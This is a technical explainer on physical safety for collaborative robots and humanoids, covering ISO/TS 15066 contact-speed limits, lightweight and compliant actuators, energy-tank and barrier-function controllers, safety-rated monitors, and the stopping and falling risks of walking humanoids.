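The treatment of trapped body parts is a more serious problem. ISO/TS 15066 allows for trapping by using the lower, slow-contact force limit, but it leaves the body part's ordinary mass in the formula, as if the person could still recoil. For the 20 kg robot and the forearm, that gives a speed limit of 0.59 m/s, more than three times the 0.18 m/s from the trapped calculation. For the chest the two results are close, at 0.24 and 0.20 m/s. Zanella and colleagues find the largest gaps at the neck, hands and arms. A limit that is too high for the hands is a particular concern because workers put their hands near machines more often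 than any other body part. The specification does make the correction for legs, giving them the mass of the whole body because a standing person can't pull a leg away.

The robot's mass is another source of error. The specification estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of the load. The true effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow:

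1 ÷ m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u.

Here u is the direction of the impact, M is a table of the arm's masses and inertias, and J describes how turning each joint moves the point of contact. For example, if the free end of a uniform rod hinged at the other end strikes someone sideways, the rod acts as if it had a third of its mass, because the parts near the hinge barely move. If it strikes lengthwise, the hinge doesn't let it move in that direction, so the rod acts as if it were as heavy as its mounting. The specification's rule would give half the rod's mass in both cases.

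*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative" and proposes limiting the robot's energy directly, with software that tracks how much energy the controller may use. Zanella and colleagues agree that the rule usually overestimates the mass, but add that it underestimates the mass in some postures, so the robot may then move too fast. Replacing the rule would therefore improve safety as well as speed.

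The limits largely leave out long periods of contact. A worker who carries a panel with a robot all day may strain muscles and joints without ever being hit, and Zanella and colleagues report that existing standards don't address such injuries.

### How much speed does missing information cost?

An installation that cannot detect which body part is in the way must assume it is the most easily injured one. Zanella and colleagues calculate how much this slows the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm, with no tool or load attached. They place its hand at points 5 cm apart throughout its reach and work out the effective mass in 20 directions at each point. The fastest case assumes that the system knows the arm's true effective mass and the body part in danger, and that nothing can trap the person. The later columns of the table show how much of that speed remains when the system has less information.

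| Body part | Average limit with full information | Using the specification's mass rule | Also allowing for trapping | Also assuming the face is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 57% | 27% | 6% |
| Forearm and wrist | 1.69 m/s | 78% | 20% | 6% |
| Hand and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 90% | 14% | 5% |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 70% | 47% | No further change |

The mass rule lowers the permitted speed a lot near the chest and little near the hand, as the worked example would predict. Accounting for trapping lowers it more near the hand than near the chest. Assuming that the face is at risk then limits the robot to about 0.10 m/s everywhere, which is well under half of the speed left for the other body parts. At that speed, a one-metre movement takes about ten seconds.

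These limits were calculated for one small arm, and they show how fast it may move, not how many parts it produces. They still suggest that much of the slowdown people blame on safety comes from uncertainty about where the person is. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial installations don't track people closely enough to recover the lost speed. This is partly because the technology is immature and partly because smaller firms prefer a simple, cheap system.

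The robot may be able to recover some of its speed without sensors. If the layout keeps the robot's arm at waist height and nobody has a reason to bend down beside it, the integrator can argue for using the limit for the hand or the chest. Removing surfaces that could trap a person's arm also helps recover speed.

### Building a strong arm that hits softly

Designers can also reduce the mass that hits a person, most obviously by making the robot's links lighter. Lighter links help most where the formula is strictest, which is when the robot hits the trunk or a trapped body part.

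Padding acts as a second spring between the robot and the body. Two springs in a row are softer than either alone, so the same blow produces less force. By the specification's values, a 4 kg robot without padding may touch a person's skull at up to about 0.23 m/s. A cover with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre would raise the calculated limit to about 1.3 m/s, but it would have to be more than 26 mm thick to compress that far without stiffening. The chest is already softer than the skull, so the same padding would raise the limit there only about two and a half times.

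Weight causes a different difficulty, because the motors of an ordinary arm must hold up the arm before they can lift anything else. Suppose a 10 kg arm has its centre of mass 0.4 m from the shoulder. Holding it level takes a torque, or turning force, of

10 × 9.8 × 0.4 = 39 newton metres.

Holding a 5 kg load 0.8 m from the shoulder takes another 39 N·m of torque, on top of the torque that holds up the arm. If something else carries the arm's weight, a motor half as strong can hold the load.

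A counterweight can do this, but it makes the moving arm heavier. Johnston and colleagues avoid most of the extra mass by using springs and cams. As a joint turns, a wire wraps around a cam and stretches a spring, and the cam's shape sets how much torque the spring supplies at each angle. Earlier methods could match the weight exactly in theory, but they sometimes required cams that the wire couldn't follow or springs that had to stretch too far. Johnston and colleagues accept an approximate balance so that the mechanism can be built. They also prefer to keep the parts in the robot's base, because springs and gears in the links would add mass where it does the most harm.

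Balancing mainly limits how hard the arm can squeeze, because it allows weaker motors. It does less to soften the first blow, though smaller motors are also lighter, which helps.

The motors add more to that blow than their weight suggests. If a motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, the gearbox multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning part, the rotor, by 100², or 10,000. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² then acts like 1 kg m² at the joint. If the robot's hand is half a metre from the joint, this has the same effect as adding 4 kg at the hand, which may be more than the link itself weighs.

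A series elastic actuator puts a spring between the gearbox and the link. In a quick collision, the link can stop while the motor's rotor keeps turning and winds up the spring, so the person feels mainly the link's mass. However, a soft spring makes the link harder to control, because the link responds late to its motor and tends to swing back and forth around its target.

A variable-stiffness actuator can tighten and loosen this connection during a movement. In one design, two motors pull on a joint from opposite sides through springs, much as the muscles at the front and back of the upper arm pull on the elbow. When both motors pull harder, the joint stiffens, but only if the springs get stiffer as they stretch, which ordinary springs do not.

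None of these springs protects a hand from slow crushing, because a spring under steady load passes on the full force. A slip clutch can help by disconnecting the motor when the torque at the joint exceeds a set level, even if the controller detects nothing. The same torque limit also restricts how much the arm can lift.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to get a similar benefit from software. Their controller measures outside forces and drives the motors so that the arm responds as if it had less mass, which raises its speed limit under the formula. In simulations of a simple three-joint arm and the Panda, it allowed higher speeds than conventional controllers. A real collision would be a harder test, because in the spring model the force peaks about 9 milliseconds after a 4 kg robot strikes a forearm. Unlike a lighter link, the controller would depend on its sensors and motors responding within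 that time.

### The fastest motion that is still safe

A light, springy arm may move faster without injuring anyone, but it may take longer to settle at its target. To compare designs fairly, robotics researchers have asked how quickly each could complete a movement with the best possible controller while keeping the injury from a collision at any instant below a chosen level. They call this the safe brachistochrone problem, from the Greek for "shortest time".

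One version measures injury with the Head Injury Criterion, which comes from car-crash research. It combines the head's average acceleration with the time the acceleration lasts:

HIC = T × (average acceleration)^2.5,

where T is the duration in seconds and the acceleration is in multiples of gravity. A value of 1,000 goes with extremely severe head injury, and about 100 may be suitable for a machine that normally works in contact with people. For a rigid arm the value rises with speed to the power of 2.5, so doubling the speed makes it nearly six times worse.

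In one example, a joint's link has an effective mass of 0.1 kg and its motor adds 1.2 kg. If the joint has a soft cover and hits a 4 kg head, keeping the HIC to 100 limits its speed to about 2 m/s. By the same formula, the limit would rise to about 2.8 m/s if a spring isolated half of the motor's mass from the impact, and to near 10 m/s if it isolated all of it, because nearly all the danger comes from the motor.

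For a rigid joint the problem has an exact answer. The motor accelerates as hard as it can until the arm reaches the safe speed, holds that speed, and then brakes as hard as it can. Over a distance d, with acceleration a and a safe speed v, the whole movement takes

T = d/v + v/a.

If the arm never reaches the safe speed, it accelerates for half the distance and brakes for the other half. With an acceleration of 5 m/s² and no speed limit, a one-metre movement takes 0.9 seconds. Under the slow-contact limits for a free chest, a 4 kg robot needs 2.2 seconds and a 20 kg robot needs 4.2 seconds. More powerful motors would hardly shorten either time. At 0.24 m/s, the heavier robot spends less than a tenth of a second speeding up and slowing down, so even an infinitely strong motor would save less than that.

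That result shows that giving up power does not always reduce output. Once the speed limit determines how fast the arm moves, a designer loses little by fitting a smaller motor, and may gain if the smaller motor makes the arm lighter. The arm still needs enough strength for lifting and pushing.

With a spring in the joint, the answer has to be calculated numerically. A very stiff spring couples the motor's mass to the arm, which keeps the safe speed low. A very soft spring allows a high speed but makes the arm slow to start and hard to settle. Movements take the least time at a stiffness between these extremes, so a safe arm is faster with some springiness than with a rigid joint.

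Replacing the single motor with two improves on this. A strong, heavy motor drives the joint through a spring, and a weak, light one drives it directly and handles the quick corrections. With the same total torque, this arrangement performs better than a single motor on a spring when the spring is soft, but there is almost no difference when it is stiff.

A variable-stiffness joint can do better still by being stiff as it starts and stops and soft while it moves fast. In the calculations, it outperforms the pair of motors once its stiffest setting is about three times its softest. One set of conical springs falls short of that, with a ratio of only 1.5, while artificial muscles driven by compressed air reach 9 but respond slowly and need an air supply. The calculations also assume that the stiffness can change instantly, and they cover only one joint moving between two points, so a real arm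 would gain less.

### The cost in payload and cycle time

A robot must move more slowly near people when it carries a load, even if its motors can easily manage the weight. The specification's rule counts half the mass of the arm's moving parts and all of the load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts has an effective mass of 10 kg when empty and 20 kg when it carries a 10 kg load. That load lowers its slow-contact limit near a free chest from 0.31 to 0.24 m/s. A 30 kg load would lower the limit to 0.20 m/s, and the load's edges might lower it further.

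Robohub's *Safety concerns for collaborative robots* (2014) reported that the cobots then working without cages carried at most 22 pounds (10 kg) and moved much more slowly than caged robots. The article attributed both limits to the rules for working in contact with people. At the workshop it covered, Esben Østergaard, a founder of the cobot maker Universal Robots, warned that very strict requirements would keep small firms from using the robots.

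Newer research focuses on how safety slowdowns affect a robot's cycle time. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports that these slowdowns significantly lengthen the cycle, whether the robot uses power and force limiting or speed and separation monitoring. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds that they make cycle time hard to predict, because they depend on where the person is. For a factory that plans each station around a fixed cycle, the uncertainty may be as much of a problem as the delay.

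The time lost to a speed limit depends on the job. Suppose a robot has a 20-second cycle and spends 8 of those seconds moving and the rest gripping and waiting. Halving its speed adds 8 seconds, or 40%, to the cycle. If the worker beside it needs 30 seconds for their own part, the slower robot doesn't delay the work. Speed limits therefore slow production most where the robot sets the pace, and those jobs are also good candidates for a fence and a faster machine.

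The comparison also changes if the alternative is a team with no robot. Zanella and colleagues cite Julie Shah's 2011 MIT doctoral thesis for the finding that people and robots working together can cut cycle times by up to half compared with people alone. The same source reports 85% less idle time when the robot takes account of what its human partner is doing. A workshop with no room for a fence can use these figures, but they don't help a firm choose between a slow robot and a fenced one.

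Several of the newer proposals try to recover lost time without making the robot stronger. The scheduling paper's system learns from a factory's records when safety slowdowns occur, so it can give the robot tasks where the person is less likely to be in the way. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also accounts for whether a person is speeding up or slowing down, so that the robot doesn't brake more than necessary. It points to newer safety-certified sensors that track people in real time. Such systems restore the robot's speed only while the sensors and software correctly locate the person.

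## Can software make a powered robot as safe as an unpowered one?

Software can also limit the energy a robot's motors deliver, even when it can't tell where people are. If such a limit always held, a strong arm could be gentle near people and still do heavy work the rest of the time.

### What passivity guarantees

Most of this work starts from passivity, the control engineers' limit on the energy that a system can give out. For a robot in contact with something, the condition that Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, set out becomes

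V(t) − V(0) ≤ ∫ F × v dt.

V is the energy stored in the robot and its controller, F is the external force on the robot, and v is the speed of the point where that force acts. Force times speed is power, so the integral is the net energy that has flowed into the robot. A robot that starts with 5 joules and receives 3 from a person's push can give back at most 8.

A motor that imitates a spring may not be passive, even though a real spring is. Suppose a controller simulates a spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre and responds a millisecond late. When a hand presses in at 0.1 m/s, the motor pushes back slightly too little, and when the hand moves out again, it pushes slightly too hard. A real spring pressed in by one centimetre would store and return 0.5 joules, but the simulated spring returns about 0.02 joules more than the hand put in. If nothing absorbs the extra energy,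 each bounce is bigger than the last and the arm starts to shake. A stiffer simulated spring adds more energy per bounce, which is why a motorised virtual wall becomes unstable if the designer makes it too stiff.

When a passive robot touches a passive object, any energy that leaves one enters the other. The total can't grow, so vibrations can't grow without limit. The designer therefore doesn't need to know whether the object is a table or a car door. In *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, Colgate and Hogan (1988) proved that passivity is also necessary: for any robot that isn't passive, there is some passive object that makes it unstable on contact. Their proof covered linear systems that exchange energy through a single force and speed. In *Converse passivity theorems*, Khong and van der Schaft (2017) extended it to nonlinear systems, in versions that require the robot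 to lose some energy as it moves. Without such loss, a passive robot and a passive object could swing against each other forever, so Hogan warns in *Interaction Stability*, a set of lecture notes, that passivity and stability are different.

The guarantee also assumes that whatever the robot touches is passive. Khong and van der Schaft call this assumption "not completely unreasonable" for an unknown environment. It holds for a table but may fail for a person or another robot, because muscles and motors can add energy.

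### How an energy tank works

An energy tank makes almost any controller passive. The tank is a number in the software that represents the energy the controller may still spend. The designer sets its starting level, and the software then repeats three steps many times a second:

1. Multiply the force that the controller wants from the motors by the measured speed, which gives the power.
2. Subtract the energy spent during that time step from the tank. When the motors slow the robot down, the power is negative and the tank gains energy.
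3. If the tank has fallen below a small reserve, cut the controller's command to zero, unless the command would refill the tank.

A controller that pushes with 20 newtons at 0.5 m/s uses 10 watts, so it empties a 2-joule energy tank in 0.2 seconds.

Califano and colleagues stress that the controller can command any force and doesn't have to imitate a physical device such as a spring. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) applies the method to learned controllers. A designer can limit the energy of these controllers without knowing how they compute their commands.

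The tank can also refill with the energy that damping removes from the robot's motion. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) does this for flying robots and keeps the tank's energy between a lower and an upper bound. Without an upper bound, a robot that brakes often could store enough energy to hit something much harder than its designer intended.

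Some jobs need a steady supply of energy. Califano and colleagues give walking as an example, and describe a supervising program that can refill the tank. The limit then depends on that program working correctly, because a faulty one can keep refilling the tank.

Cutting the command can leave a task unfinished, so one proposal used a formula in which the tank's energy approaches zero without reaching it. Califano and colleagues simulated a 1 kg mass under a steady force of 1 newton, with 1 joule in the tank. The tank ran out of energy after about 1.4 seconds, and the equations broke down.

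### A passive robot can still hit hard

The tank's starting level determines how fast the robot can go. If all the energy goes into motion, the speed is

v = √(2 × energy ÷ effective mass).

A robot with an effective mass of 4 kg can reach about 7 m/s if its energy tank holds 100 joules, and 1 m/s if the tank holds 2 joules. The robot is passive in both cases, but the contact limits allow it only 0.93 m/s for a brief blow to a chest that is free to move. With the larger tank it could hit someone at more than seven times the permitted speed, and with the smaller one it could still slightly exceed the limit.

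Zanella and colleagues warn that researchers often mistake passivity for safety. A robot with a large but finite store of energy meets the definition of passivity but can still release that energy dangerously fast. An energy tank doesn't change the controller's commands until it runs out. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* similarly criticizes a very full tank as little more than a trick for completing a proof.

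A small energy tank limits the work a robot can do. To meet the limit for a trapped chest, a 4 kg robot's tank could hold only about 0.4 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram bag four centimetres. The designer can choose not to count the energy used for lifting, but the software then needs an accurate figure for the load's weight. If that figure is too high, the motors push upwards with extra force that the tank doesn't account for.

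Refilling the tank makes its starting level harder to choose. Zanella and colleagues describe a method that subtracts the energy held in the controller's simulated springs from the safe energy limit. With a limit of 2 joules and 0.5 joules in the springs, the tank would start at 1.5 joules.

Limiting a robot's total energy doesn't limit how suddenly the robot can use it. A 4 kg arm with 2 joules available can accelerate to 1 m/s over one second, with a force of 4 newtons, which gives a person time to move away. It can also reach that speed in a hundredth of a second, within half a centimetre, with a force of 400 newtons. The average power is 2 watts in the first case and 200 in the second. Zanella and colleagues therefore argue for limiting power as well as energy. A controller can do this by adding damping or by putting a "valve" on the tank to restrict how fast energy leaves it. A valve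 also makes a larger tank less risky. Combining the two limits is still difficult. One recent design enforces a chosen power limit but can't also enforce a chosen maximum energy, which makes it hard to check against ISO/TS 15066.

Neither limit prevents a steady squeeze. A motor that presses on a trapped arm without moving delivers no power, so it draws no energy from the tank. A robot with 2 joules available could squeeze a trapped forearm with nearly 400 newtons, about two and a half times the permitted force, and keep squeezing without using up its remaining energy. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that someone clamped against a wall may be unable to escape even after the robot stops. A robot with an energy tank therefore also needs a force limit and a way to release the person.

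### Filters that correct a command

An energy tank takes no account of where the robot is going. A safety filter can, by checking each command before it reaches the motors and changing it only as much as safety requires. The designer first defines a safe set, meaning all the positions and speeds that the robot may have. A function h is positive inside this set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a simple version, the filter enforces the rule

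rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If the robot can always find a command that obeys the rule, h is a control barrier function. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second. As Zhang, Li and Figueroa (2024), in *Constrained Passive Interaction Control*, put it, the filter selects the allowed command closest to the one that the main controller asked for.

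Suppose h is the distance to a boundary around a worker, and γ is 2 per second. An arm 50 cm from the boundary may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 10 cm it may approach at up to 0.2 m/s, and at the boundary it has to stop approaching. If the main controller commands 0.15 m/s at 10 cm, the filter changes nothing, but if it commands 0.8 m/s, the filter lowers the speed to 0.2 m/s. The filter doesn't limit motion along the boundary.

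This example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly, which a heavy arm can't do. Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions*, use a barrier function that includes the arm's energy:

h = k × c − kinetic energy.

Here c is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge, and k is a setting. The permitted kinetic energy shrinks to zero at the edge, so a heavier arm has to slow down sooner.

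Shaw Cortez and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier filter that used this function. If someone pushes the arm outside the permitted region, h becomes negative and the filter requires it to rise at once. This is impossible for an arm at rest, and as an arm slows towards rest, the force required can grow without limit, so the filter could make the arm lurch. Their version pulls the arm back passively instead, and they ran it on a six-joint arm in a task involving contact with a person.

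Zhang and colleagues deal with a conflict between passivity and other safety rules. An arm that gives way to every push can end up hitting itself or something nearby, so their controller keeps the arm passive only when its other limits allow. When it can't satisfy all of those limits, it keeps the joints within their range and the arm clear of itself, but may relax the limit on collisions with outside objects, which is the one that would cover a bystander. The controller also relies on neural networks to estimate which arm positions lead to a collision, so it can enforce the wrong boundary even if the proof behind it is correct.

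### Does better control end the choice between strong and safe?

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) claimed in its magazine in November 2025 that robots have traditionally been either strong and fast or slow but safe, and that software from its spin-off Versatile Robotics ends this compromise. DLR's page about the company, *Versatile Robotics*, adds that the software guarantees safety when robots and people touch. Neither source gives measurements, but the company page lists a patent for a "modular, passive tracking controller". One of the company's founders is the lead author of *MPTC*, the research paper on that controller by Englsberger, Dietrich and colleagues.

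The controller is for robots that do several tasks at once, such as placing a foot while keeping the torso upright. It simulates a spring and damper for each task, then finds the motor commands that come closest to satisfying all of them. When tasks conflict, it gives less weight to those with a larger effective mass. Englsberger and colleagues prove that this weighting keeps the whole robot passive if the targets stand still and the motors stay within their limits.

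The researchers simulated DLR's humanoid TORO walking and pushed its left foot with 60 newtons for 0.3 seconds. The foot strayed by at most 51 mm, and the robot kept walking. The real TORO then took six steps of 15 cm each. It walked robustly overall, but with position errors that they attribute to joint friction and inaccurate motor torques. They also report that the controller needed little tuning compared with a common alternative.

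These results support the claim that the controller is stable and practical. They don't show that it is safe to be hit by a robot using it, because the tests didn't measure the force of a collision with a person. Englsberger and colleagues also have no formal proof for conflicting tasks with moving targets, and they state that passivity is no longer guaranteed once the robot reaches the limits on its motors or footing. A strong robot is most likely to reach those limits when it is working hard or when someone pushes it.

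The controller is also designed to leave the robot's natural inertia unchanged, which makes it less sensitive to errors in its model of the robot. The mass that strikes a person and the contact-speed limit therefore stay the same. DLR's claim is most plausible for robots that move slowly to avoid vibrating or overshooting. For robots that move slowly to limit harm in a collision, the company would need to show measured contact forces at speeds above the current limits.

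### Limits in code and limits in the body

Even a complete proof applies only to the robot it describes. An energy tank needs a correct speed reading and motors that deliver the commanded force. A barrier-function filter usually also needs a good model of the arm and its surroundings. Both need the code to run as written. The table compares them with an unpowered guide on a level floor.

| Fault | Energy tank | Barrier-function filter | No drive motor |
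|---|---|---|---|
| The load is heavier than expected | Still limits the energy | May brake too late | Adds no energy |
| The speed sensor sticks at zero | Counts no spending, so the limit is lost | Uses the wrong speed | Adds no energy |
| A camera misses a person | Still limits the energy | Doesn't steer clear of that person | Adds no energy |
| A bug or an attacker changes the code | The limit may be lost | The limit may be lost | Adds no energy, but may steer the wrong way |

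Once the speed sensor sticks at zero, only the size of the motor limits how much energy it can deliver.

While everything works, however, software can do things that an unpowered body can't. A motorised arm can brake a heavy load before it reaches someone, but an unpowered cobot with no brake keeps rolling. Software can also change its limits during the job, whereas a small motor is equally weak whether or not anyone is nearby. Zanella and colleagues describe an energy tank whose limit depends on which part of a person's body is closest.

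A powered robot with good software may therefore be safer than an unpowered one in normal use, but not necessarily when its controller fails.

### Safety-rated hardware

Designers can reduce that risk by enforcing the limit outside the main controller. A safety-rated monitor is a separate, simpler system that checks the robot's speed, position or force and stops the motors when a reading passes its limit. It typically has two channels that check each other, so if one sensor sticks, the readings differ and the robot stops. Engineers can test a small monitor much more thoroughly than a large motion-planning program, and a fault in the planner doesn't change the monitor's limits.

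Such a monitor can still fail. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety systems by how often they may fail dangerously, and level d, a common requirement for robots, means less than once in a million hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots running nonstop would operate for about 88 million hours a year, so it could have up to 88 such failures a year and still meet that requirement. Few of these failures would injure anyone, because the robot would also have to exceed a limit while a person was in the way, before someone repaired the monitor. The rate doesn't include deliberate attacks.

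Separation also costs money. A press release from idw, a German science news service, describes robot hardware that runs ordinary and safety-related computing on the same board, which can reduce the number of parts. The designers of such a board must make sure a fault in the ordinary software can't disturb the safety functions. The same release describes DynaSafe, a system that tracks people in three dimensions and adjusts the safety areas around them, so the robot's safety again depends on the tracking.

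Other hardware limits force without any computing. Fraunhofer IPA's *Safety technologies and tools* describes a unit for robots that press parts together. A permanent magnet holds the unit closed with 200 newtons, and a compressed-air cylinder pushes the other way with 100 newtons, so a force of 100 newtons is enough to release it. If the robot traps a hand, the unit gives way and turns the squeeze into a brief, free impact. ISO/TS 15066 sets higher limits for such impacts, so the robot can approach faster. The unit works only in the direction in which the robot joins the parts, and if the air pressure failed, the magnet would hold with its full 200 newtons, twice the intended limit.

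## What if cutting the power makes a robot dangerous?

A safety monitor that detects a fault usually switches off the motors. This works well for a factory arm bolted to the floor. When the power goes off, spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints and hold the arm in place without a computer or battery. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive, because removing the power puts it into its safe state. It may still drop a load or keep a hand trapped, but it won't start a new movement.

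A walking humanoid falls without power because its motors hold it up as well as move it, so it isn't fail-passive. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch with the rules for ordinary machinery the fail-passive gap. A humanoid's safe state is standing still and balanced, which lasts only while its sensors, software and motors keep working.

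An emergency stop therefore gives people less control over a humanoid than over a factory arm. The arm's button cuts the power whatever the controller is doing, but the humanoid's button can only send the controller a command to stop, and the controller may be what has failed.

### Stopping a robot that has to keep its balance

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell around the Unitree G1, a small humanoid. The robot walks between two stations beside a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. Its space measures 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through it, covers the open side.

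The curtain and an emergency stop button feed a safety-rated industrial controller. When someone breaks a beam or presses the button, the controller sends a coded stop message by radio to a program on the robot's computer. That program commands the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot can't move again until an operator acknowledges the stop by hand.

Engineers already know how to assess everything in this chain up to the point where the stop command leaves the controller, so whatever they can't assess must come after it. Ding and colleagues use the cell to find where.

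They compare their cell with a published Siemens design for an ordinary emergency stop. That design ends in two contactors, heavy-duty switches that disconnect the motors. Either one can cut the power alone, and the controller monitors both, so it can detect a contactor that sticks while the other still works. Manufacturers also know how many switching cycles a contactor lasts. Engineers use these facts to calculate about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for the pair, or one in roughly 690 million hours. The complete chain, including the button and controller, has a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Level e, the strictest grade in ISO 13849-1, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, so the design meets it easily.

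The humanoid's cell uses a radio link, an ordinary onboard computer and the balancing policy in place of contactors. The balancing policy is the manufacturer's software for keeping the robot upright. Nobody has established its failure rate or how it behaves under each possible fault.

Testing alone could hardly demonstrate that failure rate. To support a claimed interval between failures with 95% confidence, a test has to run without failure for about three times that interval. For level e that means 30 million hours, or a thousand robots running day and night for more than three years. A software update during the test would cast doubt on the results collected before it.

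Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They ran three trials of each of four failures: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link and stopping the controller. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell.

This is good evidence that the robot responds to a lost connection, but twelve trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of about one in five. The trials also relied on the balancing software, because none of the four methods disabled a joint, a balance sensor or the robot's battery. Ding and colleagues leave false alarms, tolerance of lost messages and stopping distances at different speeds to a later study. They don't claim that the complete humanoid meets any safety grade.

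### How far away should people stay?

The time a robot takes to stop determines how far from it the light curtain must be. The standard ISO 13855 gives the rule:

S = K × T + C.

S is the smallest safe distance between the curtain and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the time from when someone breaks a beam until the machine stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it.

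The table gives the range that Ding and colleagues report for each part of T. The totals are simple sums.

| Stage | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects someone | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| The signal enters the controller | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| The controller runs its program | 15 ms | 40 ms |
| The radio delivers the message | 30 ms | 39 ms |
| The robot's computer handles it | 5 ms | 20 ms |
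| The robot comes to a balanced halt | 300 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Total | 365 ms | 1,120 ms |

Ding and colleagues round the slowest total to 1.1 seconds. The distance is then

1,600 × 1.1 = 1,760 mm,

or 1.76 metres, before adding C or the robot's own movement. A curtain that can detect objects 30 mm thick adds about 13 cm for C. If the robot is walking towards the person at 0.5 m/s, it may add up to another 55 cm, for a total of about 2.4 metres. Even the 1.76 metres is longer than the short side of the cell, so a curtain along the edge of such a small space would be too close unless the robot kept to the far end.

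The worst case is longer, because the 39 milliseconds for the radio assumes a working link. If the link fails just as someone breaks a beam, the robot may take up to 192 milliseconds to detect the loss and begin to stop. That raises T to almost 1.3 seconds, which matches the slowest stop in the communication tests, and raises the distance to about 2 metres before the other additions.

Stronger brakes can shorten the stopping time of many machines, but a walking robot is harder to stop quickly. It can slow down fast when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step and put that foot where it can catch the body's weight. Stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over. The designer therefore has to plan for the stopping time at the worst moment in a step, even though most stops will be faster.

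A fall can also endanger people beyond the place where the robot was meant to stop. A toppling humanoid can hit someone as far away as its own height, or further away if its arms are stretched out.

### Why a taller robot falls so much harder

The energy available in a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height through which its centre of mass drops. For an 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, that is about

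80 × 9.8 × 0.9 = 706 joules,

seven times the energy of the 200 kg cobot that was rolling at 1 m/s. A robot of the same proportions and half the height has an eighth of the mass, or 10 kg, and falls half as far. It releases about 44 joules, a sixteenth as much. In general, fall energy rises with the fourth power of a robot's height.

The head also lands fast. If a robot topples stiffly, like a pole, and its feet don't slip, the top reaches the floor at

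speed = √(3 × gravity × height).

That is 7.3 m/s for a robot 1.8 metres tall, far above the speeds that the contact limits allow for a robot arm. The formula doesn't include the robot's mass or the strength of its motors.

Weakening a robot's motors protects people less from a humanoid than from a fixed arm, because a humanoid can fall and the energy of a fall comes from gravity. Weaker motors may also make falls more likely, because a stumbling robot needs quick, strong legs to catch itself. Ding and colleagues list motors reaching their limits as one way a robot can lose its balance. A smaller, lighter body reduces the energy of a fall without this drawback, because it also takes less force to keep upright.

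Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, made a similar argument about size in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He had felt quite safe walking within centimetres of half-sized humanoids, but he warned against assuming the same of full-sized ones. Doubling every dimension multiplies a robot's mass by eight, and Brooks says its energy rises by the same factor. That is correct for two robots moving at the same speed, but in a fall the extra height doubles the energy again. He adds that a bigger robot needs disproportionately thick legs, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, so the real increase in mass and energy is larger.

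Brooks also worries about the motors. People walk with springy muscles and tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next. Some mechanical walkers can go down a gentle slope with no power supply. Today's humanoids are stiff by comparison, and they recover from a stumble by driving a lot of energy into their legs. If the recovery succeeds, the legs release that energy by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls, its legs can swing freely and hit whatever is nearby.

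He advises staying at least 3 metres from any full-size robot that is walking. He doesn't derive the figure from measurements, and part of his caution comes from having been too close to Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell a few years ago. But 3 metres is not excessive, because a robot that size can fall 1.8 metres in any direction, reach further with its arms and stagger before it lands.

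### Light humanoids and strong ones

Companies that want humanoids to work close to people can make them light and gentle, or build stronger machines and rely on better control. 1X promotes its home humanoid, NEO, as light and gentle, but only impact and fall tests would show how much protection the design gives.

A 30 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.85 metres releases about 250 joules when it falls, roughly a third of the 80 kg robot's energy. In Universal Robots' *Beyond human imitation*, the company's technology chief David Brandt says that a falling robot of 30 kg or more can injure someone. He applies a standard risk assessment to the function that prevents falls, reasoning that people will often be close to the robot and that someone with their back to it can't get out of the way. He concludes that the function needs at least level c, which means fewer than about three dangerous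 failures in a million hours, where everyone wears protective footwear and there are no children or stairs. In less controlled places it needs level e.

Universal Robots sells robot arms, which may compete with humanoids for the same work, so it has a reason to stress the faults of humanoids. Still, Brandt's reasoning follows the usual method. A maker that disagreed would have to show that falls are less harmful or easier to avoid.

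A lighter humanoid is also less able to carry things. If a 30 kg robot holds a 15 kg box 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 13 cm, which may bring it close to the robot's toes. For an 80 kg robot, it moves only 6 cm. The lighter robot can lean back to compensate, but it has less room to recover if someone bumps into it.

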